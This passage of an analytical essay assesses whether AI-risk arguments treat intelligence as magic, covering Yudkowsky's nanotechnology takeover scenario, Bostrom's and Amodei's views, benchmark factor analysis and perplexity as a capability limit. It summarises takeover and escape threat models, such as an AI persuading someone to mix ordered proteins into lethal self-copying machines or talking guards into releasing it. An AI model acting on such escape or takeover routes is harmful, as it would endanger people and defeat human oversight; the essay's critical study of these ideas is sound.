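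Data can only separate theories that predict different data, and here Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels. This undermines the best defence of Yudkowsky, which is that a webcam image contains far more bits than are needed to pick out the right theory. A program that states the equations of general relativity might take about a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while one uncompressed image of 640 by 480 pixels has over seven million. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. If Einstein's theory takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely and remains so after the third frame.

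Yudkowsky could be right in a weaker sense, since he says only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, and "perhaps not the dominant" one. A superintelligence could well think of it, since mathematicians had invented curved geometry before Einstein needed it. Even titotal's spaceship is close to Einstein's starting point, that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. However, a theory on a very long list of candidates isn't usable knowledge. titotal concludes that "Intelligence is not magic", because deductions need suitable observations. But titotal adds that this shouldn't reassure anyone much, because a real AI would have far more than two frames.

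### Nanotechnology in a few days

The humans in Yudkowsky's story win by designing tiny machines. They trick one of the aliens into mixing vials that arrive in the post, and the contents assemble into machines that build better machines. Yudkowsky presents much the same plan as a real possibility in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In this plan, an AI with internet access orders proteins from a laboratory and persuades someone to combine them. The result is self-copying machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone within the same second. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but that he hears this less since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it.

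The story's timetable depends on the humans thinking about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so that half a billion years pass for the humans while three days pass for the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares now use a much smaller number. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it would do about 82 years of thinking in three days, compared with half a billion years in the story.

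Yudkowsky and Soares make the technical case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the supplement. Algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, that can copy themselves in less than a day. Each contains ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that biology is far from the limits of physics. Evolution can only make small changes that are each immediately useful, and it builds mostly with proteins, whose shape depends on forces many times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, with a diamond or corundum shell, that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a real one.

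This is a respectable argument that much better tiny machines are possible. It gives little evidence of how quickly anyone could build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Freitas's exact design might not work. They also praise the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked out in 1959 that every book ever written could fit in a speck of dust. By their figures, after more than sixty years of work by a huge industry, a modern memory card holds 1/57 of the information he had in mind and takes up more space. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but the industry spent most of those decades learning how to build the devices.

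The timetable therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares say that designing such machines "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they don't expect testing to take very long, though they call this their best guess. They defend it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they accept the point of Amdahl's law, that slow experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, and replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast.

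These writers still think a clever AI could spend less time on experiments. It could find the answer in old data, look for a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept improving their methods. But finishing a 15-year project in 13 years is a much smaller speed-up than their argument needs. The project supports their argument better in another way, because most of the sequencing happened in the final two years, once better equipment existed.

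Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, grants that these methods could make research much faster, but says that inventing microscopic self-copying factories might still be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacts similarly in a blog post that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's story, the AI releases machines that consume the Earth's surface within hours or days, and Aaronson says part of him "screams out that there must be practical bottlenecks" that the story leaves out.

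Engineers could narrow this disagreement. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for studies of how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs working at human speed, or at a hundred times human speed. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Until someone does the same for nanotechnology, the claim that it would take days is a guess, even though this is the most important number in the scenario.

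Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on the nanotechnology scenario. In the supplement to their book, they write that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if the AI had no technology that let it win at once, and the book's takeover story deliberately avoids giving the AI a general ability to build things atom by atom. They still think the AI "probably will have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage". Refuting the nanotechnology scenario would therefore refute one of their predictions, but not their main argument.

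### The blacksmith and the refrigerator

Yudkowsky and Soares know that readers will think of magic. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement's page for the chapter "We'd Lose", lists questions that their book answers, including the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes their best guess from that chapter, that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They compare this to the Aztecs facing guns, and they also imagine teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator.

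The blacksmith is the better example, because he could make every part correctly and still be astonished when the box got cold. He doesn't know that a gas cools as it expands, so the box does something he thought the laws of physics ruled out. Quirk thinks the chapter successfully illustrates Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks concluded that claims about such technology can't be tested, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should expect surprises.

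Their supplement cites another of Clarke's laws, that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. They apply it only to feats that physics is known to permit. That restriction is sensible, because scientists have long been right that perpetual motion is impossible.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) summarizes a bolder version of the argument, which it attributes to "speculators". A chimp might think that humans couldn't reach him up a tree, since he could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. In the same way, things that look physically impossible to us might be possible for someone much smarter. But the chimp can't rule out teleportation any more than he can rule out helicopters, and humans can't teleport. His ignorance gives him reason to be unsure how safe he is, but he can't infer from it how many more inventions there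 are to find.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post that also expects machines to defeat us, describes the conquistadors defeating the Aztecs through ordinary attacks and sieges. The conquistadors had gunpowder, steel and better resistance to disease, and the Aztecs' political position was fragile. The post predicts that our own defeat would be "nonmagical and legible", and even boring. Someone who thinks the nanotechnology scenario is absurd would need a different objection to this account.

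### How much room there is above us

The more careful writers start from the physical limits of the human brain. In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that the brain evolved under constraints that machines don't share, including limits on its size, energy supply and signal speed. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, partly because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres. In that time, light in a glass fibre travels about 250 kilometres, so in principle a computer that wide could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

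These figures show that physics allows something much bigger and faster than a brain, but not how much smarter it would be. A chip can be faster than a neuron and still have to do in sequence what billions of neurons do at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their comparison covers only steps that must happen one after another. Landauer's bound likewise leaves plenty of room for more energy-efficient computing, but it doesn't show what anyone could do with that efficiency.

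Bostrom's book describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines a copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

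The magic objection is much stronger against some forms of superintelligence than others. A fast mind could do what people do, only sooner, which requires no unexplained power. Bostrom adds that the physical world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it would prefer to work with digital objects. A collective superintelligence is a larger and better organised version of a company or a scientific field. The objection is strongest against quality superintelligence, because nobody can say in much detail what it would think of without being as clever as it is. A forecast that relies on this form therefore needs other evidence, such as games in which machines have found moves that people missed.

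*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from people at MIRI, argues that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, and that machines usually become far better than people at a task soon after they can do it. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. That is good evidence against such a ceiling, but the result may not carry over to other tasks, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself.

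In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim (2025) doubts that anyone knows whether the rest of the world is like chess. People can follow most of a superhuman chess program's moves, even when its style is strange. If the rest of the world is similar, a superintelligence would be a very good player of games we understand. If not, its ability could keep growing until nobody can follow what it does. Either kind of machine could be dangerous without being all-powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares say that being far ahead on just one or two dimensions might be enough to make an AI dangerous.

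### Feats that people have already managed

Some also argue for more room by citing what unusual people can do. Besides Rainbolt and his photos, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives four examples. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after 20 minutes in a helicopter. Carlsen has played chess against ten people at once while blindfolded. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone. The Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his business from prison, an example meant to cast doubt on the idea that people could safely confine a superintelligence.

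Readers of the LessWrong copy disputed most of these examples. They argued that a camera can do what Wiltshire does, and that blindfold chess is less rare than it looks because strong players already have to picture positions several moves ahead. Surrendering is often the sensible choice for robbers surrounded by police, so Voss may have talked them into what was good for them anyway. El Chapo's brother ran the business while he was inside, and associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, so his case is better evidence for the power of money and connections than for that of intelligence. One reader suggested a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

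The best defence in the comments is that an AI might have all these abilities at once. One reader compares it to a superhero who can copy the skills of everyone he meets. Another asks why anyone should expect this, since very smart people don't acquire such a range of abilities, and says the comparison assumes most of what it is meant to prove. The post's author replies that language models already have expert or at least above-average knowledge of many fields. That is a fair answer about knowledge, but talking a guard into unlocking a door is a different skill, and its success also depends on the guard.

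### Amodei's five limits

Amodei takes a different position from both Yudkowsky and the sceptics. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks they would have more than a small effect but would not transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

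He borrows his method from economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Amodei therefore asks how much one more unit of intelligence achieves when other things are scarce, and he names five things that can hold it back:

1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
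2. **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being smarter might not help them much.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down even technologies that work.
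5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei accepts nearly all the limits on which Kelly bases his charge of thinkism, but the two disagree about what happens next. Amodei expects these limits to slow AI heavily at first and then less, as AI finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. It might, for example, develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He thinks that progress in biology has depended on a fairly small number of discoveries, and that some of them came late because nobody had thought of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes.

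Amodei's forecast for biology may still be far too optimistic, but he names the things that would slow progress, and critics can dispute each one. Despite this, *The Engineer as Magus* likens his vision to Renaissance magic, comparing him with Agrippa, who seems to have thought that magic and mechanics would one day meet. It addresses his claims more directly when it cites Ramani and Wang's reasons for doubting that intelligence can get around the bottlenecks.

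The list is also less reassuring about AI risk because Amodei wrote it for an AI that does what people want. Such an AI would wait for a clinical trial to finish, but he recognises that a hostile one wouldn't ask for permission, so the fourth limit only partly applies in the cases that worry people most.

### Where the objection fits

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly lead to systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each part makes a claim about direction, speed and scale. Williams accepts the direction but is sceptical about the speed and scale. He expects slower self-improvement, more uneven machines and more gradual change, partly because claims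 about the largest and fastest transformation in history need very strong evidence. He doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive, though, and says even the strongest ones don't count against the direction.

By this test, denying that intelligence is magic commits a writer to very little. Amodei denies it and still predicts a speed-up that Williams would question. Yudkowsky grants that intelligence has limits but places them so far away that they hardly affect his forecasts. In *AGI Ruin* he says only that the upper bounds on learning from evidence "seem very high".

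The charge that AI risk arguments treat intelligence as unlimited power therefore fits almost none of the leading writers, though it does fit a cruder version of the argument that people do make. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco or on tech blogs is about the kind of event in Vernor Vinge's science fiction, where AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously".

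The charge of unexplained power is harder for Yudkowsky to answer. It applies to the apple passage, if he meant that the frames would single out general relativity, and to his timetable for nanotechnology, which rests mostly on a guess about testing. His older writing still bears on his current case, since Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the basic story in roughly the first two thirds of the 2025 book to blogs and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008. Yudkowsky can reasonably expect a stronger player to win without naming the moves, as in "Belief in Intelligence", but he can't use that reasoning to predict how long the game will last.

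Bostrom doesn't treat intelligence as magic when he describes speed and collective superintelligence, because he explains where the extra ability would come from. Carlsmith and Amodei also avoid the objection by describing what would limit that ability. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is the least open to it, because its machines win with a few ordinary advantages. To answer these writers, a sceptic has to argue about how large the advantages would be and how soon the limits would take effect.

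## Evidence on whether one scale fits AI ability

The size of a machine's advantages over people would depend partly on whether its abilities improve together. If a model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at planning and persuasion too, one number could describe most of what it can do. If the abilities are separate, developers have to build them one at a time, and a machine could be superhuman at proofs for years while still being bad at running a shop. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. The method that grew out of his work needs only a table of test scores, so researchers can use it on AI models too.

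### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43.3 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 43.3 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 30 | 43.3 |

The mean score on every test is 50. Guessing 50 for all twelve scores misses six of them by 20 points each. Statisticians square such errors before adding them, which gives 6 × 20² = 2,400. Someone who knew each model's average could instead guess that average for all three of its tests. These guesses are exactly right for A. For B, they miss by 13.3 points on maths and 6.7 on each of the other two tests, so the squared errors add up to about 267. C and D each add the same amount, for a total of 800.

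One number per model removes 1,600 of the 2,400, so it "explains" two thirds of the variance. That number is the table's general factor. (Strictly, it is the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that sets aside whatever is unique to each test.) Equal weights are best here because the three tests are interchangeable. With real data, statisticians first put all the tests on the same scale, then have a computer find the weighted average that leaves the smallest errors. Repeating this on the leftover errors gives a second factor, then a third.

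The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.5. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component explains

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

which is two thirds for three tests and r = 0.5. Even if r is 0, the share is 1/k and not zero. A first factor always explains something, so researchers compare theirs with what they get from random numbers in a table of the same size.

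A strong general factor can also hide large differences in particular skills. B, C and D have the same average, but B is bad at maths, C at coding and D at law. A dominates all three, and none of the three dominates another. A client who needs a contract would much prefer C to D, but the general factor doesn't distinguish between them.

### What the factor shows in people

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.5, and the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance, according to the summary in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. These correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have several wholly separate intelligences.

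The correlation between test scores doesn't show that one mechanism causes them all. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern, which almost nobody disputes, from the claim that a single capacity in the brain produces it. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that the pattern arises because every test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. That is roughly the correlation found in humans, even though the example assumes no general ability.

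The factor also gives no information about minds outside the group that took the tests, because its weights come from how those people differ from each other. Height and shoe size are correlated in people, for example, but that correlation doesn't help predict the foot size of another species.

### Factor studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and cut the list to 591 by removing near-copies. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. By this measure, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

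Other researchers have found similar results with different models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and three components explained about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models and concludes that many popular tests measure the same thing. Krakauer found the highest share, but from only 19 models.

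| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Epoch AI turns this pattern into a public score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Few models have taken all of them, so the index works by stitching. If one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, then test 2 puts everything on the same scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model an ability, a, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a steepness, s. The expected score is

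1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%.

This formula assumes a single scale, so a good ranking from the index doesn't prove that one exists. Better evidence is that the formula's predicted scores are close to models' actual scores.

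### Time, size and the choice of tests

Scores on two tests can correlate across AI models just because both rise over time. Suppose coding and law scores each rise by 10 points a year because developers hire separate teams to work on them. Scores for a mix of models from 2021 and 2025 will then correlate almost perfectly, even though the two abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

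Krakauer checked by subtracting the trend over time from every score, and the first factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%. But models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size and cost. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The general factor may therefore largely reflect how much each developer spent. A forecaster can still use it, because more spending will probably improve all of a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that training a model on maths makes it better at law.

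The choice of tests matters at least as much. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single collection, and the three on specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or more with each other, so they were almost the same test. None of the 12 involved spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac concede that this probably inflated their factor, and they avoid calling it intelligence. A one-factor model also fitted their data badly, and they got a good fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading. Earlier studies also disagree on the number of factors. Ruan and colleagues report that one study found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance on two leaderboards, while another found three factors on a different set of tests.

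With a broader set of tests, the general factor gets weaker but doesn't disappear. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance. Even that may be too high, because Epoch AI filled gaps in its table with scores from the most similar models, which probably makes models look more consistent than they are. But Epoch AI also finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. If the general factor only reflected near-identical tests, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

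Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The first figure rests on eight models and the second on four, and Krakauer admits that four are too few to confirm a second factor. The drop could also have occurred because the old tests became too easy. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate between tests.

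His other evidence for hidden specialised abilities is that after he subtracts the general factor, the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. The subtraction itself nearly guarantees this result. When a model's average is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders have to add up to about zero, so when one is high, the others tend to be low. Five such remainders with equal spread have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The exceptions are more informative, because competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). This suggests that solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate skills.

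### Jagged ability

All these studies compare models with each other, whereas sceptics who say that AI has jagged ability, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, are comparing models with people. The studies and the sceptics can both be right, because comparing models with each other can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. Suppose the example above had a fourth test, on which A, B, C and D all scored zero and every child got full marks. The models' scores on it wouldn't vary, so it wouldn't affect the general factor, which would still explain two thirds of the variance.

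Factor analysis can detect differences between models. In Epoch AI's analysis, only one component besides the general factor stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models that score high on it are good at office tasks and at operating a computer, but worse than expected at questions about videos and at research-level maths. A colleague who was shown the list of tests said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

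Kaplan's figures, below, include a clearer example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 model at predicting text but clearly worse on tests of problem solving. OpenAI released both models within months of each other in 2025, so age can't explain the difference.

Epoch AI uses "Claudiness" to distinguish between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

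That gap didn't last. By October 2026, an internal Claude model had found a new algorithm for 3-SAT. This doesn't settle whether one scale fits AI ability, because Anthropic may have invested in maths specifically, or the model's maths may have improved along with its general ability.

The difference matters greatly to the argument about superintelligence. In a deep world, a machine that made itself much better at AI research would probably become better at persuasion as a by-product, which is close to what the scalar view predicts. In a contingent world, it would have to work on persuasion separately, with data and practice specific to that skill. It could still become better than people at everything if someone kept paying for this work, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to doing so. But the process would be slower, and people would have more chances to notice which abilities a developer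 was paying to improve.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a single measure that rival companies could use to compare their progress. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict text. If he is right, how well a program predicts text should track its intelligence.

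Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is low if it gave a high probability to the piece that actually came next. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

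Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this measure and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists more of Pachocki's numbers, including about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

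Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He doesn't say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Setting such a limit requires a way to measure how smart a machine is.

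Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's own curve and three objections. (He is not the Jerry Kaplan who compared intelligence to beauty.) His main objection is that perplexity measures only what a model learns in the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

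His evidence combines perplexity, which he calls loss, with Anthropic's internal index of ability. The loss figures here come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, and the Chinese report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same index scores:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
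| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting text but 15.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap is more than a year of progress. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic's scale seems to be close to the public one, on which o1 scores 142.7.

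His second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. His third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

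Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view of perplexity in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's graph, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after the first stage. He still thinks the measure is useful, partly because it has started to improve quickly again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but can't rule out.

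The figures are a serious problem for perplexity as a measure of intelligence, but not for the idea of a single scale, since Kaplan's best evidence against perplexity is another single-number measure. They do support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that equally plausible measures of intelligence would give different answers, because the two measures here rank two models in opposite orders. But the two are not equally plausible for every purpose. The measure that tests finished models is better for judging what a finished model might do.

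### Predicting new abilities

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying of the graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A thermometer is useful because people know what happens at 0 and at 100 degrees. Pachocki could place the appearance of research mathematics at about 0.76 only after it had happened.

A single scale would be much more credible if it could predict how well newer models do on kinds of task it has never included. The fair test is to fit an index on older models, freeze it, and compare its predictions with the newer models' results on those tasks.

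Ruan and colleagues have come closest to this. They fitted their formulas on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on computing power. In a separate experiment, they predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, using only models that were much worse at it. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, again with good results.

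This is strong evidence that AI abilities are orderly, and it fits poorly with the view that each ability is separate from the rest. But Ruan and colleagues used three numbers per model, because three usually predicted best. Programming skill was especially important for predicting how well a model would perform as an agent, and an overall average would have obscured it. Their work supports describing models by a short list of abilities more than by a single scale.

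Epoch AI suggests a harder test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Researchers also tend to notice the benchmarks on which the best models do badly, and a collection of those would make AI seem more jagged than it is.

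The test should compare the index with a forecast based only on release dates. That forecast would look fairly good because newer models are better at almost everything, so the index has to be more accurate than it is. The test should also include forecasts based on two or three factors. If the index alone predicts performance as well as three factors do on tasks such as negotiating with a hostile stranger or running a business for a month, the scalar view will have much stronger support than its critics expect. If models with the same index score perform very differently on those tasks, the critics will have been right about the abilities that matter most for power.

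Researchers can place a new task on the scale only if at least a few older models sometimes succeed at it. When every model scores zero, they learn that the task is hard but not how hard, so they can't use the index to predict whether the first success is one year away or twenty.

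## Evidence on how much thinking achieves without experiment

Running a business for a month also differs from a maths test because the result depends on how customers respond, however clever the plan. Kelly thinks most progress depends on feedback from the outside world, and he calls forgetting this "thinkism". If he is right, AI should advance fastest where thought alone is enough and slowest where someone has to wait for the world to respond. The 2026 results allow a rough check because they cover work that needs different amounts of contact with the world, from none in mathematics to almost constant contact in factory work.

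Success rates on such different tasks are hard to compare. Making progress on 9% of a list of open problems in mathematics is much more impressive than packing 96% of the parts on a production line. A more useful measure is how AI compares with the best people at each task, and how quickly that has changed.

### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down even when the fluid starts out flowing smoothly. The model proved that they can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. (The controversy was over rumours about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.)

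According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for this problem, and the company says that 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours. One agent would have needed about a century to put in the same hours. OpenAI could compress the work this much because nobody had to wait for anything except the computers. Mathematicians do run experiments of a kind, but these run on computers too. Quanta Magazine describes how Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder in 2013 to look for a breakdown in the Euler equations, a simpler version of the same problem.

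On 6 October OpenAI followed this with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 papers in 372 groups from the same internal model, which had been given about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that each of the 372 results either resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, and that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, based on figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

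The model made substantial progress on about one in eleven of the 4,000 problems. That result is hard to judge without knowing how OpenAI chose them, but mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, or at least had left them unsolved. The other ten in eleven show that thinking can get stuck even when no experiment is needed. Some of those problems may need ideas that nobody has had yet, and a few may have no proof.

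Work on the Riemann hypothesis gives a better sense of the speed. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but in the process had raised the share of those points proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

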